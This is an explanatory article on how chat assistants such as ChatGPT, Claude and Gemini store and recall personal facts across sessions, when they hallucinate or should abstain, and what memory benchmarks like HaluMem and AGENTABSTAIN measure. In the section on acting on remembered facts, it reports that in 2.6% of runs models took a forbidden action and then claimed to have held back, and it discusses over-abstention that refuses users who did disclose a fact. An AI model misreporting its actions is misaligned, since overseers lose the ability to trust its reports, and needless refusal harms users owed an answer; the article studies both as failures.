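# Hallucination and abstention when a chat assistant must recall facts from much earlier sessions

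## How a chat assistant carries facts between sessions

A chat assistant is a program that answers a person's messages using a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At first, these assistants carried over no information from earlier conversations. Since 2024, their makers have added memory features so that users don't have to repeat details such as their job or diet.

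An assistant with memory may state a personal detail that the user never gave. This is a form of hallucination, which means presenting false or unsupported content as fact. The assistant may also lose a detail that the user did give. When the evidence is missing or too weak, it can abstain, or decline to give a specific answer.

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an assistant, and a history is a series of sessions. Suppose that in session 3, while planning a dinner, a user says her sister Mara is allergic to peanuts. In session 60, she asks what she is allergic to herself, and then asks for the name of Mara's dog. She has never mentioned an allergy of her own or any dog, so a good reply to each question would tell her that, perhaps with a reminder about Mara's allergy in the first.

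### Why the model does not remember session 3

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, describes two sources of information that a model can use. Parametric memory is the knowledge that training leaves in the model's numerical parameters, and the context is the text that the model receives along with the current request. Training had ended before session 3, and chatting doesn't change the parameters. The model could therefore use the remark about Mara only while it was in the context, and session 4 began with a new context.

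The same holds inside a single session, though the user does not notice it. At every turn the software sends the whole conversation to the model again, which makes the chat feel continuous. The conversation must fit within the model's context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic puts the window of its flagship models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a session nears the limit, the application has the model summarise the conversation so far and replaces the original text with the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction. It can drop details, so a passing remark about peanuts might be lost before a very long session ends.

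A fact carries over from one session to the next only if something outside the model stores it and gives it back to the model. In the tutorial's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes a note. On Thursday, the software inserts that note before the user's first message.

### Three ways to supply the past

The Tuesday note is an example of the first method, a stored profile. The system keeps a collection of short facts about the user, such as "sister Mara, allergic to peanuts", and shows some or all of it to the model in later sessions. A profile takes little compute to read and is easy to display to the user. Its weakness is that someone or something, usually a language model, must predict in session 3 which facts will matter in session 60. The profile may also not keep the exact words of the user's remark.

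Searching old conversations postpones that decision until a question arrives, because the system keeps the messages themselves and looks through them then. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) built a typical version in *Memory Makes the Difference*. They saved each turn (a user message and its reply) as a separate entry, with a date if one was available, and ranked the entries by similarity to the new question. One of their ranking methods counts shared words. Others convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Either kind would probably rank session 3 high for a question about allergies, regardless of whose allergy the question was about.

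In full-history reading, the system gives the model the entire past record. Sixty ordinary sessions fit easily into a million-token window, but longer histories do not always fit. In one of the two data sets that Wang and colleagues used, an average history runs to about 500 sessions and 776,000 words, and a text usually has more tokens than words. The method is also expensive, because the software must send the record again with every message. Even when the history fits, the model may not use it well. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

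### The chain from remark to answer

Four steps lie between session 3 and the reply in session 60. Write Sₜ for session number t, Mₜ for the memory store after that session (the notes, facts or past messages that the system keeps outside the model), q for the new question together with the current session so far, and a for the reply. Then

**Mₜ = Update(Mₜ₋₁, Extract(Sₜ)),  a = Answer(q, Retrieve(q, Mₜ))**

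Extraction turns a session into entries for the store. From session 3, it should produce an entry with the person, the allergen and preferably the date. Update reconciles the new entries with the existing ones by adding, merging, changing or deleting entries. Retrieval selects entries or old messages for the current question, in the example from M₅₉. Finally, the model writes a reply from the question and the retrieved material.

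The first half of the formula takes its own earlier output as input. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of errors in programs that let a language model plan and act, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) also define memory recursively, as a function of the old memory, the latest action and the latest observation. They point out that mistakes in the middle of such a process can spread and accumulate before anything shows in the output. A wrong entry from session 3 goes through 56 more updates before session 60, and any of them might correct it or merge it into something worse.

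Retrieval is also difficult because the same entry can help with one question and mislead on another. Wang and colleagues classify retrieved memories by their role. An answer memory contains what the user wants to know, a clarifying memory identifies which person or event the question is about, and an enriching memory makes the reply more helpful. A distracting memory looks relevant but misleads, and an irrelevant memory is off topic. The peanut remark is an answer memory for "What is Mara allergic to?" and a distracting memory for "What am I allergic to?" The two questions share nearly all their words, so a similarity score does little to separate them.

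The three methods rely on different steps of this chain. A profile relies mainly on extraction and update. A search over raw messages stores them unchanged, so it relies on retrieval to find the relevant ones. Full-history reading returns everything, so the answering step has to do all the selecting.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

All three products mix a profile with some use of old chats, and they write the profile in different ways.

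According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of June 2026, ChatGPT's memory feature began in April 2024 as a list of "saved memories". ChatGPT wrote these during a conversation, mostly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without any request. The 2026 version is built on that process and also updates memories as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. With the older list, ChatGPT could still suggest takeaway food in Singapore after the user had returned home.

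According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can view a memory summary and correct it, either by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting that. A Sources panel under a reply may list the past chat, saved memory, file or connected email that contributed to it. The summary can omit details that ChatGPT may still use, and the panel may not show every factor behind a reply. If ChatGPT wrongly told the user in the example that she was allergic to peanuts, she might not find the faulty entry in the summary to correct it. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from.

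Claude writes its profile of the user during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the profile as a set of separate topics that users can open, edit or delete, in the settings or by telling Claude what to change. An older version, still used on some Enterprise plans, produces a single summary and updates it every 24 hours. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. The search appears as a step in the conversation, and the reply links to the chats it used.

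Claude does not store sensitive information, which Anthropic says includes health, unless the user opts in. In Mara's case, if a sister's allergy counts as health information, session 3 leaves no entry. Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something for this reason. Only a paying user could still recover the remark through a search of old chats. Google's Gemini, by contrast, may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise replies.

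That rule comes from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it. With memory on, Gemini refers to saved chats and generates "personalised insights" from them. Paying subscribers got this feature first, and 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) reported its extension to everyone else in February. Users can ask Gemini in a follow-up message whether it used any past chats, but for a long time they had no good overview of what it had gathered. In November, Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026) described a page that provides one. It sorts remembered details under headings such as relationships, work and preferences, lets the user edit or delete them, and keeps a history of changes. Officially, only adult subscribers in the United States have the page,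 though Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country.

Gemini can also label a reply that draws on facts the user has asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a help page from an earlier version of the interface, says that the label is sometimes wrong.

The products handle deletion differently. Suppose the user in the example deletes session 3. In Claude, any memory entry that came from it stays until she deletes that too. ChatGPT does not automatically delete a separate saved memory along with the chat. Google tells Gemini users that they can stop Gemini from drawing on a chat by deleting it. But if a connected service such as Gmail contains the same fact, Google says that they must also disconnect the service, or Gemini may find the fact again. By default, Gemini also deletes saved chats automatically after 18 months.

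### The kinds of error

Fabrication means stating a detail about the user that nothing in the history supports, such as answering "Biscuit" to the question about Mara's dog. Misattribution means assigning a real detail to the wrong person, speaker or source, as when the assistant tells the user that she is allergic to peanuts. This can be harder to spot than a fabrication, because the detail is real and a search for "peanuts" will find it.

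Small changes to the story illustrate the other errors. If the user reports in session 40 that a doctor has retested Mara and she can now eat peanuts, an assistant that still warns against peanuts in session 60 gives an outdated answer, one that was true earlier in the history. If session 40 is left out again and the user asks for a menu for Mara's birthday, an assistant that proposes satay with peanut sauce makes an error of omission, which is a failure to store or mention a detail the user disclosed. This may be the most dangerous of these errors, and the reply contains no sign of it.

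Each of the four steps can lead to each of these errors.

| Step | Fabrication: the dog's name | Misattribution: the user's own allergy | Outdated answer: Mara after session 40 | Omission: Mara's birthday menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model once wrote a sample pet-sitting note with the name "Biscuit" and now stores the name as a fact about Mara | The entry reads "allergic to peanuts" and names nobody | The model makes no entry for the doctor's result | The model treats the remark as small talk and makes no entry |
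| Update | A rewrite of the profile turns "Mara likes long walks" into "Mara walks her dog Biscuit" | A merger of the entries on the user and on her sister moves the allergy to the user | The new entry goes in and the old one stays beside it | A rewrite shortens the profile and drops the allergy |
| Retrieval | The search finds nothing about a dog, and the model fills the gap | The search returns a fragment of session 3 without Mara's name | The search returns session 3 and misses session 40 | The search for "birthday menu" does not match a remark about an allergy |
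| Answering | The model produces a likely name with no evidence | The model receives a correct entry about Mara and applies it to the user | The model receives both reports and uses the older one | The model receives the entry among many others and ignores it |

Retrieval differs from the other steps under fabrication because a search can only return what is in the store, so it never invents a name. It can leave the model without the fact it needs, and the model then invents one when it answers. In the other columns too, the user gets the same wrong sentence whichever step failed. "You are allergic to peanuts" could come from a bad entry 57 sessions old or from a misreading a second ago, and each needs a different repair. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about which step causes the errors.

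Abstention does not fit into the table, because it is sometimes the right reply. "You haven't told me that" is the correct reply to the question about the dog. As a reply to "What is Mara allergic to?" it is over-abstention, a refusal even though the history contains the answer. Yet if extraction missed the remark in session 3, or retrieval failed to find it, the model has an empty context for both questions.

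## When the right reply is "I don't know"

A plain answer may be wrong when the user never gave the fact, when the system lost it, and in four other situations. Each calls for a different reply. The table covers all six with variations on the story of Mara's peanut allergy.

| State of the history | Question in session 60 | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user never gave the fact | What is the name of Mara's dog? | Decline, and invite her to supply the name |
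| She gave it, but the system lost it | What is Mara allergic to? | Report that nothing turned up, and ask |
| The question has a false premise | Mara has no allergies, so can I serve her satay? | Point out the peanut allergy on record, and ask whether it has changed |
| The fact is about another person | What am I allergic to? | Decline for the user, and mention the peanut allergy as Mara's |
| The fact may be out of date: session 3 was two years ago | Can Mara eat peanuts? | Give the old answer with its date, and say it may have changed |
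| The fact is only an inference: the user has said that Mara reads every label for nuts, and no more | Does Mara have a nut allergy? | Repeat the clue, and say that it suggests an allergy without settling the matter |

A missing fact is harder to detect when the history contains a lot about the same topic. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), a test of conversational memory, bases its abstention questions on conversations that discuss a topic but never give the detail asked for. If the user had complained for months about the vet's bills for Mara's dog and then asked for the dog's name, a search would return many messages about the dog, and the model would have to detect that none of them included its name.

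Declining a question with a false premise is safer than agreeing with it, but it leaves the user's mistake in place. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured declining and correcting separately in 13 set-ups. Mem0, which keeps facts in a memory store, declined 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. It corrected only 14.6% of false premises, and mostly declined those questions too. Qwen3.5-35B, reading the full history, corrected 88.6%. The difference also reflects the models used, because GPT-4o mini, an older model, gave the final answers from Mem0's evidence. In a real conversation, the premise might also be new information. Mara may have outgrown her allergy last week, so the correction in the table ends with a question.

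Researchers disagree about when a fact is too old to use in an answer. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) gives each kind of fact a lifetime. The place where someone had lunch today has a base lifetime of two days, so 12.5 days later the test accepts only "Unknown". A café the user keeps returning to stays answerable for longer. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) instead consider the time frame of the question, so an expired event must stay out of an answer about upcoming plans but can answer a question about the past. This suits conversation better, since "Where did I have lunch with Sarah?" has the same answer two weeks later. Likewise, the age of session 3 makes it less certain that Mara is still allergic, but it remains true that the user said so on that date.

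An assistant can date its answer this way only if the memory store keeps dates and marks cancelled plans. Mullick and Tüzün gave models an outline of a memory store, with the names and counts of its entries but not their contents, and asked whether it held something stale, such as a cancelled trip. When the outline named all the outdated entries, Claude Opus 5 rated the store with the stale entry as more likely to hold something stale than an otherwise identical store without it in 94% of pairs. Two smaller models did worse with labels generated by an existing memory system than with complete labels.

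For most kinds of lasting memory, *DyadMem* (2026), another memory benchmark, requires that the user stated or confirmed the fact and that the entry names the right person. A single purchase or complaint does not prove a lasting trait. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests whether models pick up implicit cues, but it also includes questions where the only correct option is that the evidence is insufficient. An assistant can do both if it keeps the clue separate from the conclusion. For example, it can note that Mara reads labels without concluding that she reads them for herself, since she might be doing it for a child in her care.

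### How sure the assistant should be

Whether to answer depends on the chance of being right and on the harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstention earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)c. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p(1 + c) > c, or

**p > c / (1 + c)**

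If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (c = 1), the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. It rises to 80% when c is 4 and to 99% when c is 99. Getting the dog's name wrong is embarrassing, but wrongly saying that Mara can eat peanuts could put her in hospital, so the peanut question needs a far higher threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

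Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The penalty for a wrong answer, c, is then zero, and so is the confidence threshold for answering, so a guess can never score less than an abstention. If the assistant has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing the dog's name, guessing on 200 such questions would earn one point on average, while declining to answer would earn none. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, the same guesses would score −795 on average. Training that uses 1-or-0 scoring also rewards guessing.

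The calculation can also include hedged answers. Suppose a hedged answer scores 0.8 when right, because the user still has to check it, and only −1 when wrong, because she was warned. If a wrong answer without a hedge scores −4, hedging is the best choice when p is between about 56% and 94%. The assistant should abstain below that range and answer without a hedge above it.

The hard part is estimating p. The model's general knowledge doesn't help, because its training data presumably contains nothing about Mara's dog. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal recall, has the model either answer from the retrieved records or report that they are insufficient. The paper calls this a weaker guarantee than a fixed cut-off on the search score, which would take the decision away from the model. But a cut-off would let through distracting memories, such as the remark about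 Mara's peanuts when the user asks about her own allergies.

### Whether models respond to the price of an error

A model that followed the threshold rule would answer less often as the penalty for mistakes rose. Berman and Deng (*Good Memory Has ECC*, September 2026) tested this on vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. The models received a long stream of numbers or video frames and had to say whether a short sequence or an event had occurred in it, answering yes, no or unsure.

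Under the lenient payoff rule, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, so a question was worth answering at any confidence above 25%. Under the strict rule, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, so the break-even point was 80%. The prompt included both the points and the percentage. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the models should have answered every question under the lenient rule and abstained under the strict one whenever they were less than 80% confident.

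The models hardly changed how often they answered. On the number streams, Qwen3-VL answered 99.5% of the questions under the lenient rule and 99.4% under the strict one. Under the strict rule, 74.1% of its answers were right, which gave it an average loss of about 0.3 points per answer, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. Qwen3-Omni even answered more under the strict rule, 47.4% against 39.3%. Most of the models did tend to drop questions they had previously got wrong, so their choice of which questions to decline partly reflected their uncertainty.

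This evidence about chat assistants is indirect because the payoff test used open-weight models and its questions had nothing to do with users or past sessions. Berman and Deng also counted a reply as an abstention if the model ran out of space or ignored the answer format, so the figures for models that reason at length do not reflect only decisions to abstain.

Moon found much the same with text. The main experiment tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models respond somewhat better. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at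 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question. Telling a memory assistant to admit ignorance could therefore make it refuse far more often without making it any better at choosing when to refuse.

### "I can't find it" and "you never told me"

When an assistant searches earlier sessions and finds nothing, "I can't find it" is accurate, but "You never told me" may be false because the search could have missed something the user said.

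Let q be the share of questions that concern facts the user never disclosed, and r the probability that the system finds a fact she did disclose. Assume that it never mistakes something else for an undisclosed fact. It then finds nothing for all the undisclosed facts and for a share 1 − r of the disclosed ones, so

**P(never told, given nothing found) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r))**

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions concern facts the user never disclosed (q = 0.2). If the system finds 78% of disclosed facts (r = 0.78), it misses 176 of the other 800. It therefore finds nothing for 376 questions, and in 200 of those cases (53%) the user never disclosed the fact. If r is 0.95, it misses only 40, and that share rises to 83%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

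"You never told me" is also an answer, so the threshold applies to it. If a false claim loses 4 points, the assistant needs 80% confidence to make it. It would fall well short with the weaker search and barely pass with the better one. Its confidence also depends on what people ask. Users probably ask mostly about things they remember mentioning, which makes q, the share of questions about facts they never disclosed, small. At q = 0.05, even when a search that finds 95% of disclosed facts returns nothing, the claim is only 51% likely to be true.

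The value of r also depends on how the question is asked. *Keep It InMind* (2026) compared direct requests for a fact with questions that depend on it without naming it. Most systems answered the direct requests almost perfectly. With the indirect questions, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system recalled a tree-nut allergy on request and then recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. If r is 0.12 and q is 0.2, an empty search raises the chance that the user never mentioned the fact from 20% to only 22%. So a search for "birthday menu" that returns no allergies is almost no evidence that Mara has none.

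Product settings matter too. An allergy may be missing from Claude's profile only because the user has not opted in to storing health information.

It would help if the assistant searched more thoroughly before saying that a fact is absent. *MemAudit* (2026) compared complete dumps of memory stores with what the systems' normal searches returned, and found that the searches often missed evidence that was in the store. Keeping memories in a readable list makes a full check possible. In *Route to Remember* (2026), systems with a text list could look for a salary or a film title and report that there was no entry. Another method, which kept memories in the model's parameters, tended to invent a value, although the scoring overstated its fabrication rate by about a fifth. Even a complete list shows only what the system kept. After checking it, the assistant can safely say "I have no record of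 the dog's name", and the user can judge whether she ever gave it.

### When the assistant would act on the fact

Assistants increasingly place orders and send messages, so a wrong detail can do harm before the user sees any reply. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons for abstaining into eight scenarios. The benchmark covers software tasks in general, but its scenarios also apply to personal facts. Here they are for a user who wants the assistant to order Mara's birthday dinner.

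| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The order needs Mara's address, and the history doesn't contain it |
| Ambiguous action | The user asks for "the usual", and the history contains two regular orders |
| Conflicting constraints | She asks for a dish that must contain peanuts and must be peanut-free |
| High stakes | She asks the assistant to post Mara's medical history on the restaurant's public page |
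| Insufficient tools | She wants the kitchen to confirm that it can avoid peanuts, and the assistant has no way to contact it |
| Tool failure | The memory search returns an error, and the assistant has no other way to check for allergies |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says that Mara has no allergies, and a stored note says that she does |
| Emergent risk | The assistant opens the ingredient list and finds peanut oil in the chosen dish |

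In all eight cases the assistant should refuse or ask before it orders or posts anything. The tool failure is easy to overlook because a search that breaks leaves the model with no allergy warning, just as a search that finds no allergies does, but only the search that ran properly is evidence.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the model should act, and in the other a single change means it should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. They did worst on conflicting evidence, with 28% of pairs right, so they may also struggle with memory stores that keep old and new facts side by side.

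When the warning appeared only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the model had received it. In 2.6% of runs that called for restraint, the model took the action and then claimed to have held back. Models showed no more restraint when a task would change something in the outside world, which is consistent with their weak response to penalties in the payoff tests. Every task began with a single request in a simulated environment, so the results do not cover users correcting a mistake partway through. The models are also older than the best of December 2026.

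### What it costs to refuse a user who did disclose the fact

Declining whenever there is doubt also causes problems for users, even though it looks like the safest policy. Someone who explained Mara's allergy in session 3 has to explain it again. If the assistant replies "you never told me", it also wrongly contradicts the user. This would matter most to people who use an assistant because their own memory is poor, since they might believe the reply. *REMORA* treats a refusal when the memory exists and a fabrication when it does not as separate failures, each with its own harms, and argues that a fair count of failures must include both.

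The threshold can account for this by deducting a points for declining, which makes answering worthwhile when p > (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and a = 1, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. A high refusal rate on unanswerable questions is therefore not enough to recommend a system. In the tests by Long and colleagues, Mem0 was the best at declining questions about missing facts, but even early in the history it answered only 50.1% of questions about current facts correctly, compared with 69.7% for the best search-based system.

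An assistant can also refuse too often even when it has the right fact. Liu and colleagues do not count a user knowingly overriding a default as a conflict. If the user explains that a doctor has cleared Mara to eat peanuts and asks for satay, the assistant should update the old note and place the order.

Asking the user is often the easiest way to resolve doubt about a remembered fact. "I have a note that Mara is allergic to peanuts. Is that still right?" takes a few seconds to answer, but an assistant that checked every detail would save the user little effort. It makes sense to save such questions for facts where an error would be serious, and to consider which mistake would be worse. Wrongly assuming that Mara has no allergy could make her seriously ill, whereas wrongly assuming that she has one would only make her menu duller. So even on weak evidence of an allergy, the assistant can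 leave out the peanuts and tell the user why, without claiming to know that Mara is allergic.

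## The view that false details enter when facts are stored

An assistant will only check a detail with the user if something casts doubt on it, and a clear, specific entry in the memory store makes the detail look reliable. Suppose that extraction wrongly recorded "User is allergic to peanuts" from session 3. When the user asks in session 60 what she is allergic to, retrieval returns this entry as the closest match, and the model answers "peanuts". Every step after extraction works correctly, and even a high threshold for answering would not prevent the error, because the retrieved entry makes the false answer look almost certain.

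On one view, most false personal details enter when facts are stored. The answering model mostly repeats what it receives, so its errors usually come from entries that were already wrong. A false entry can affect every later reply that draws on it, whereas a misreading at the answering step affects only one. If this view is right, the best remedy is to control what gets stored.

### What a planted error does

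Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *MemDoctor* by altering entries in the memory of an assistant that stores text and images and is built on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. They picked questions that the assistant had answered correctly and rewrote the entries behind them, either deleting the needed fact or replacing it with a plausible wrong value. Then they replayed the rest of the conversation, with all its later updates, and asked the questions again. Because any replay can change a model's answers by chance, they also ran a control in which they only reordered the sentences of the same entries.

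Of 133 wrong values, 80% were still in the store at the end of the conversation. They led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, against 2% in the control, and 97% of those wrong answers quoted the altered entry as evidence. Deleting a fact led to wrong answers less often, in 28% of cases against 3% in the control. A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in the store supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when something did. A remark made once, like the one about Mara's peanuts, is at greater risk because nothing else in the store is likely to support it.

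Such errors are also hard to find after the facts are stored. When the same model checked its answers against the store, without being told which were wrong, it flagged no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value.

Planting errors shows how much harm a bad entry does but not how often bad entries occur. To investigate how often they cause natural failures, Jiang and colleagues took 467 such failures from a smaller version of the assistant and replaced the output of one step at a time with a correct one, to see which replacement fixed the answer. They could trace 394 failures. In this system, 28% of the traced failures began in storage (18% in extraction and 10% in update), 34% in retrieval, and 38% in answering.

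The share is far higher for answers with no basis in the conversation. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, sorted errors on LoCoMo, a widely used set of long conversations between two people. When the conversation lacked the evidence and the system answered anyway, they attributed 97.7% of the errors to the writing of memories. When the conversation contained the answer, they attributed 63.8% to retrieval. In their example of a bad entry, a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores this as the general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches, and loses a warning about asthma.

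The 97.7% is the best single figure in support of this view, but the counting method favours it. Ha and colleagues assigned each error to the earliest step that failed, so an error that began with a false entry counts as a storage error even where a more careful model would have declined to answer because the evidence was weak.

Storage also loses facts. *WhenLoss* (2026) used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, to compare a model's answers when it received the original evidence, everything in the memory store, or only what the search returned. A drop in answer quality from the original evidence to the full store measures what storage lost, and a further drop with the search results measures what retrieval missed. It found that storage lost more than retrieval in most of the six systems it tested. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that extracted facts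 lost 14.5% more of the wording of the correct answers than the original dialogue did. Both results concern omissions, which need not lead to false answers.

The fault also varies from system to system. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *MemTrace* like that of Long and colleagues, examined 160 failures by hand. Mem0's failures often began in extraction or update. It tended to keep the gist of a remark and drop the details, and it sometimes changed the date of an entry whose content had stayed the same. EverMemOS, another memory system, made very few extraction errors. Deng and colleagues then used an automatic version of their diagnosis to rewrite Mem0's instructions at the points where failures began, which raised its score on LoCoMo from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting without the diagnosis lowered the score to 44.7%. Other researchers doubt that storage matters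 much. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) found that changing the storage method moved accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

### HaluMem: a separate score for each step

Most memory tests score only the final answer, so they don't show whether an error came from a bad entry or from misreading a good one. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores extraction, update and answering separately. The results below come from the January 2026 revision of the November 2025 release.

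The benchmark has 20 synthetic users. With the help of GPT-4o, the researchers gave each user a profile, a career and a chain of events, and then generated conversations in which the user tells an assistant about them. Because the facts existed before the conversations, the researchers could list what a memory system should extract. The data set contains 14,948 of these "memory points", short statements about the user's traits, experiences and relationships. It marks 3,122 updates, in which a new fact replaces an old one. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

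Of the 3,467 questions, 828 ask about details the user never disclosed, and 769 contain a premise that contradicts the history. To answer the rest, the assistant must recall a single fact (746), apply a known preference to a new situation (746), combine several facts (198) or give the latest state of something that has changed (180).

The questions come with two versions of each user's history. The medium version averages about 69 sessions and 160,000 tokens per user. The long version keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics, bringing each history to about a million tokens.

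HaluMem also contains 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions as if it remembered them and that the user neither confirms nor corrects. In the story of Mara, the assistant might say "since you and Mara both avoid peanuts", and the user might just start talking about dessert. A careful system would store nothing about the user's own diet.

The main measures for extraction are recall, accuracy and false-memory resistance. Recall is the share of the reference facts the system stored correctly. Accuracy is the average score of everything the system stored, so false entries lower it. False-memory resistance is the share of distractors the system left out. For updates and for answers, the benchmark reports how many were correct, false or missing. GPT-4o wrote the answers from the 20 entries each system's search ranked highest, and was also the model judge.

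Chen and colleagues tested six memory systems that developers can attach to an assistant. They could not measure extraction for Zep, which offers no way to list everything it stored from a session.

| System and set | Recall | Accuracy | Distractors left out | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers false | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, medium | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
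| Mem0-Graph, medium | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Memobase, medium | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS, medium | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory, medium | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep, medium | – | – | – | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Mem0, long | 3.2% | 46.0% | 87.7% | 98.5% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.6% |
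| MemOS, long | 81.9% | 43.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 64.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% |

Every system measured had an extraction accuracy below 62%. On the medium set, five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates. MemOS had the highest answer accuracy, at 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that errors build up during extraction and update and then spread to the answers.

The accuracy figures make the problem look worse than it is. Mem0 stored 16,291 entries on the medium set, and the 10,556 that matched a reference fact scored 86% on average. For the overall average to be 61%, the other 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%. The unmatched entries therefore account for most of the lost accuracy. Some of them are presumably inventions, but others may be trivia that no question would cover.

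The distractors are clearer evidence that false details enter at extraction, because the user said none of them. Mem0 stored 43% of the distractors on the medium set, and MemOS stored 55%. On the long set, MemOS stored 71%. Mem0 left out far more of them there, but only because it stored so little of anything, and a system that stored nothing would get a perfect score for false-memory resistance.

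When an update failed, the system had usually left the old entry in place, as when a peanut warning remains after Mara's doctor has cleared her. Fewer than 2% of updates were false. Some of the missed updates come from extraction, since a system can't revise a fact it never stored. Others may be retrieval errors, because the researchers checked each update by searching the store and looking at the ten closest entries. A correct update ranked eleventh would count as missed.

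### Lost facts and false answers

In Mem0's results on the two sets, lost memories led mostly to missing answers. Mem0 stored 16,291 entries on the other set but only 2,433 on the long set, although the facts to be stored were the same. Missing answers rose from 27.8% to 54.6% (about 930 more questions), while false answers fell from 19.2% to 17.3% (about 65 fewer) and correct answers fell by about 860. The answers Mem0 did give were also less reliable, since false ones rose from 27% to 38% of the replies not marked as missing.

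Supermemory had the opposite problem. On the long set it stored more than three times as many entries, and their accuracy fell from 60.8% to 29.7%, but its rate of false answers stayed at 22.2%. Presumably most of the extra entries came from the inserted general-knowledge questions and maths problems, and a search for a personal fact would seldom return them. A low accuracy score for stored entries is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers unless the bad entries concern the same things as the questions.

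Systems handled questions about undisclosed details and false premises relatively well, and did worst on questions that required combining facts, following changes or applying preferences. This pattern fits a store with gaps and outdated entries better than one full of invented details.

HaluMem's comparison of systems has a conflict of interest, because seven of its nine authors also helped to write the 2025 paper that introduced MemOS, the top scorer. The data set's download page, IAAR-Shanghai's *HaluMem*, summarises the first version and puts the best answer accuracy below 56%. In the revision, the best result apart from MemOS is Zep's 55.5%. The general finding that memory systems store too little and update too rarely does not depend on MemOS, but MemOS's lead needs confirmation from people with no stake in it.

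### Guesses about the user that turn into facts

Some false entries begin as plausible guesses. If the user mentions cooking for Mara every Sunday, a system might store "User values family above career". That entry is harder to check than one about an allergy, because no single remark could confirm or refute it.

Real stores contain many entries of this kind. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. The remaining entries, about 330, had a weaker basis but were not necessarily false.

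Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how readily models go beyond what a user has told them. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 then classified every claim about the user as stated by the user, a reasonable one-step inference, a stereotype, or an invention. Stereotypes and inventions together ranged from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator agreed with Claude's classifications on about 90% of 400 sampled claims.

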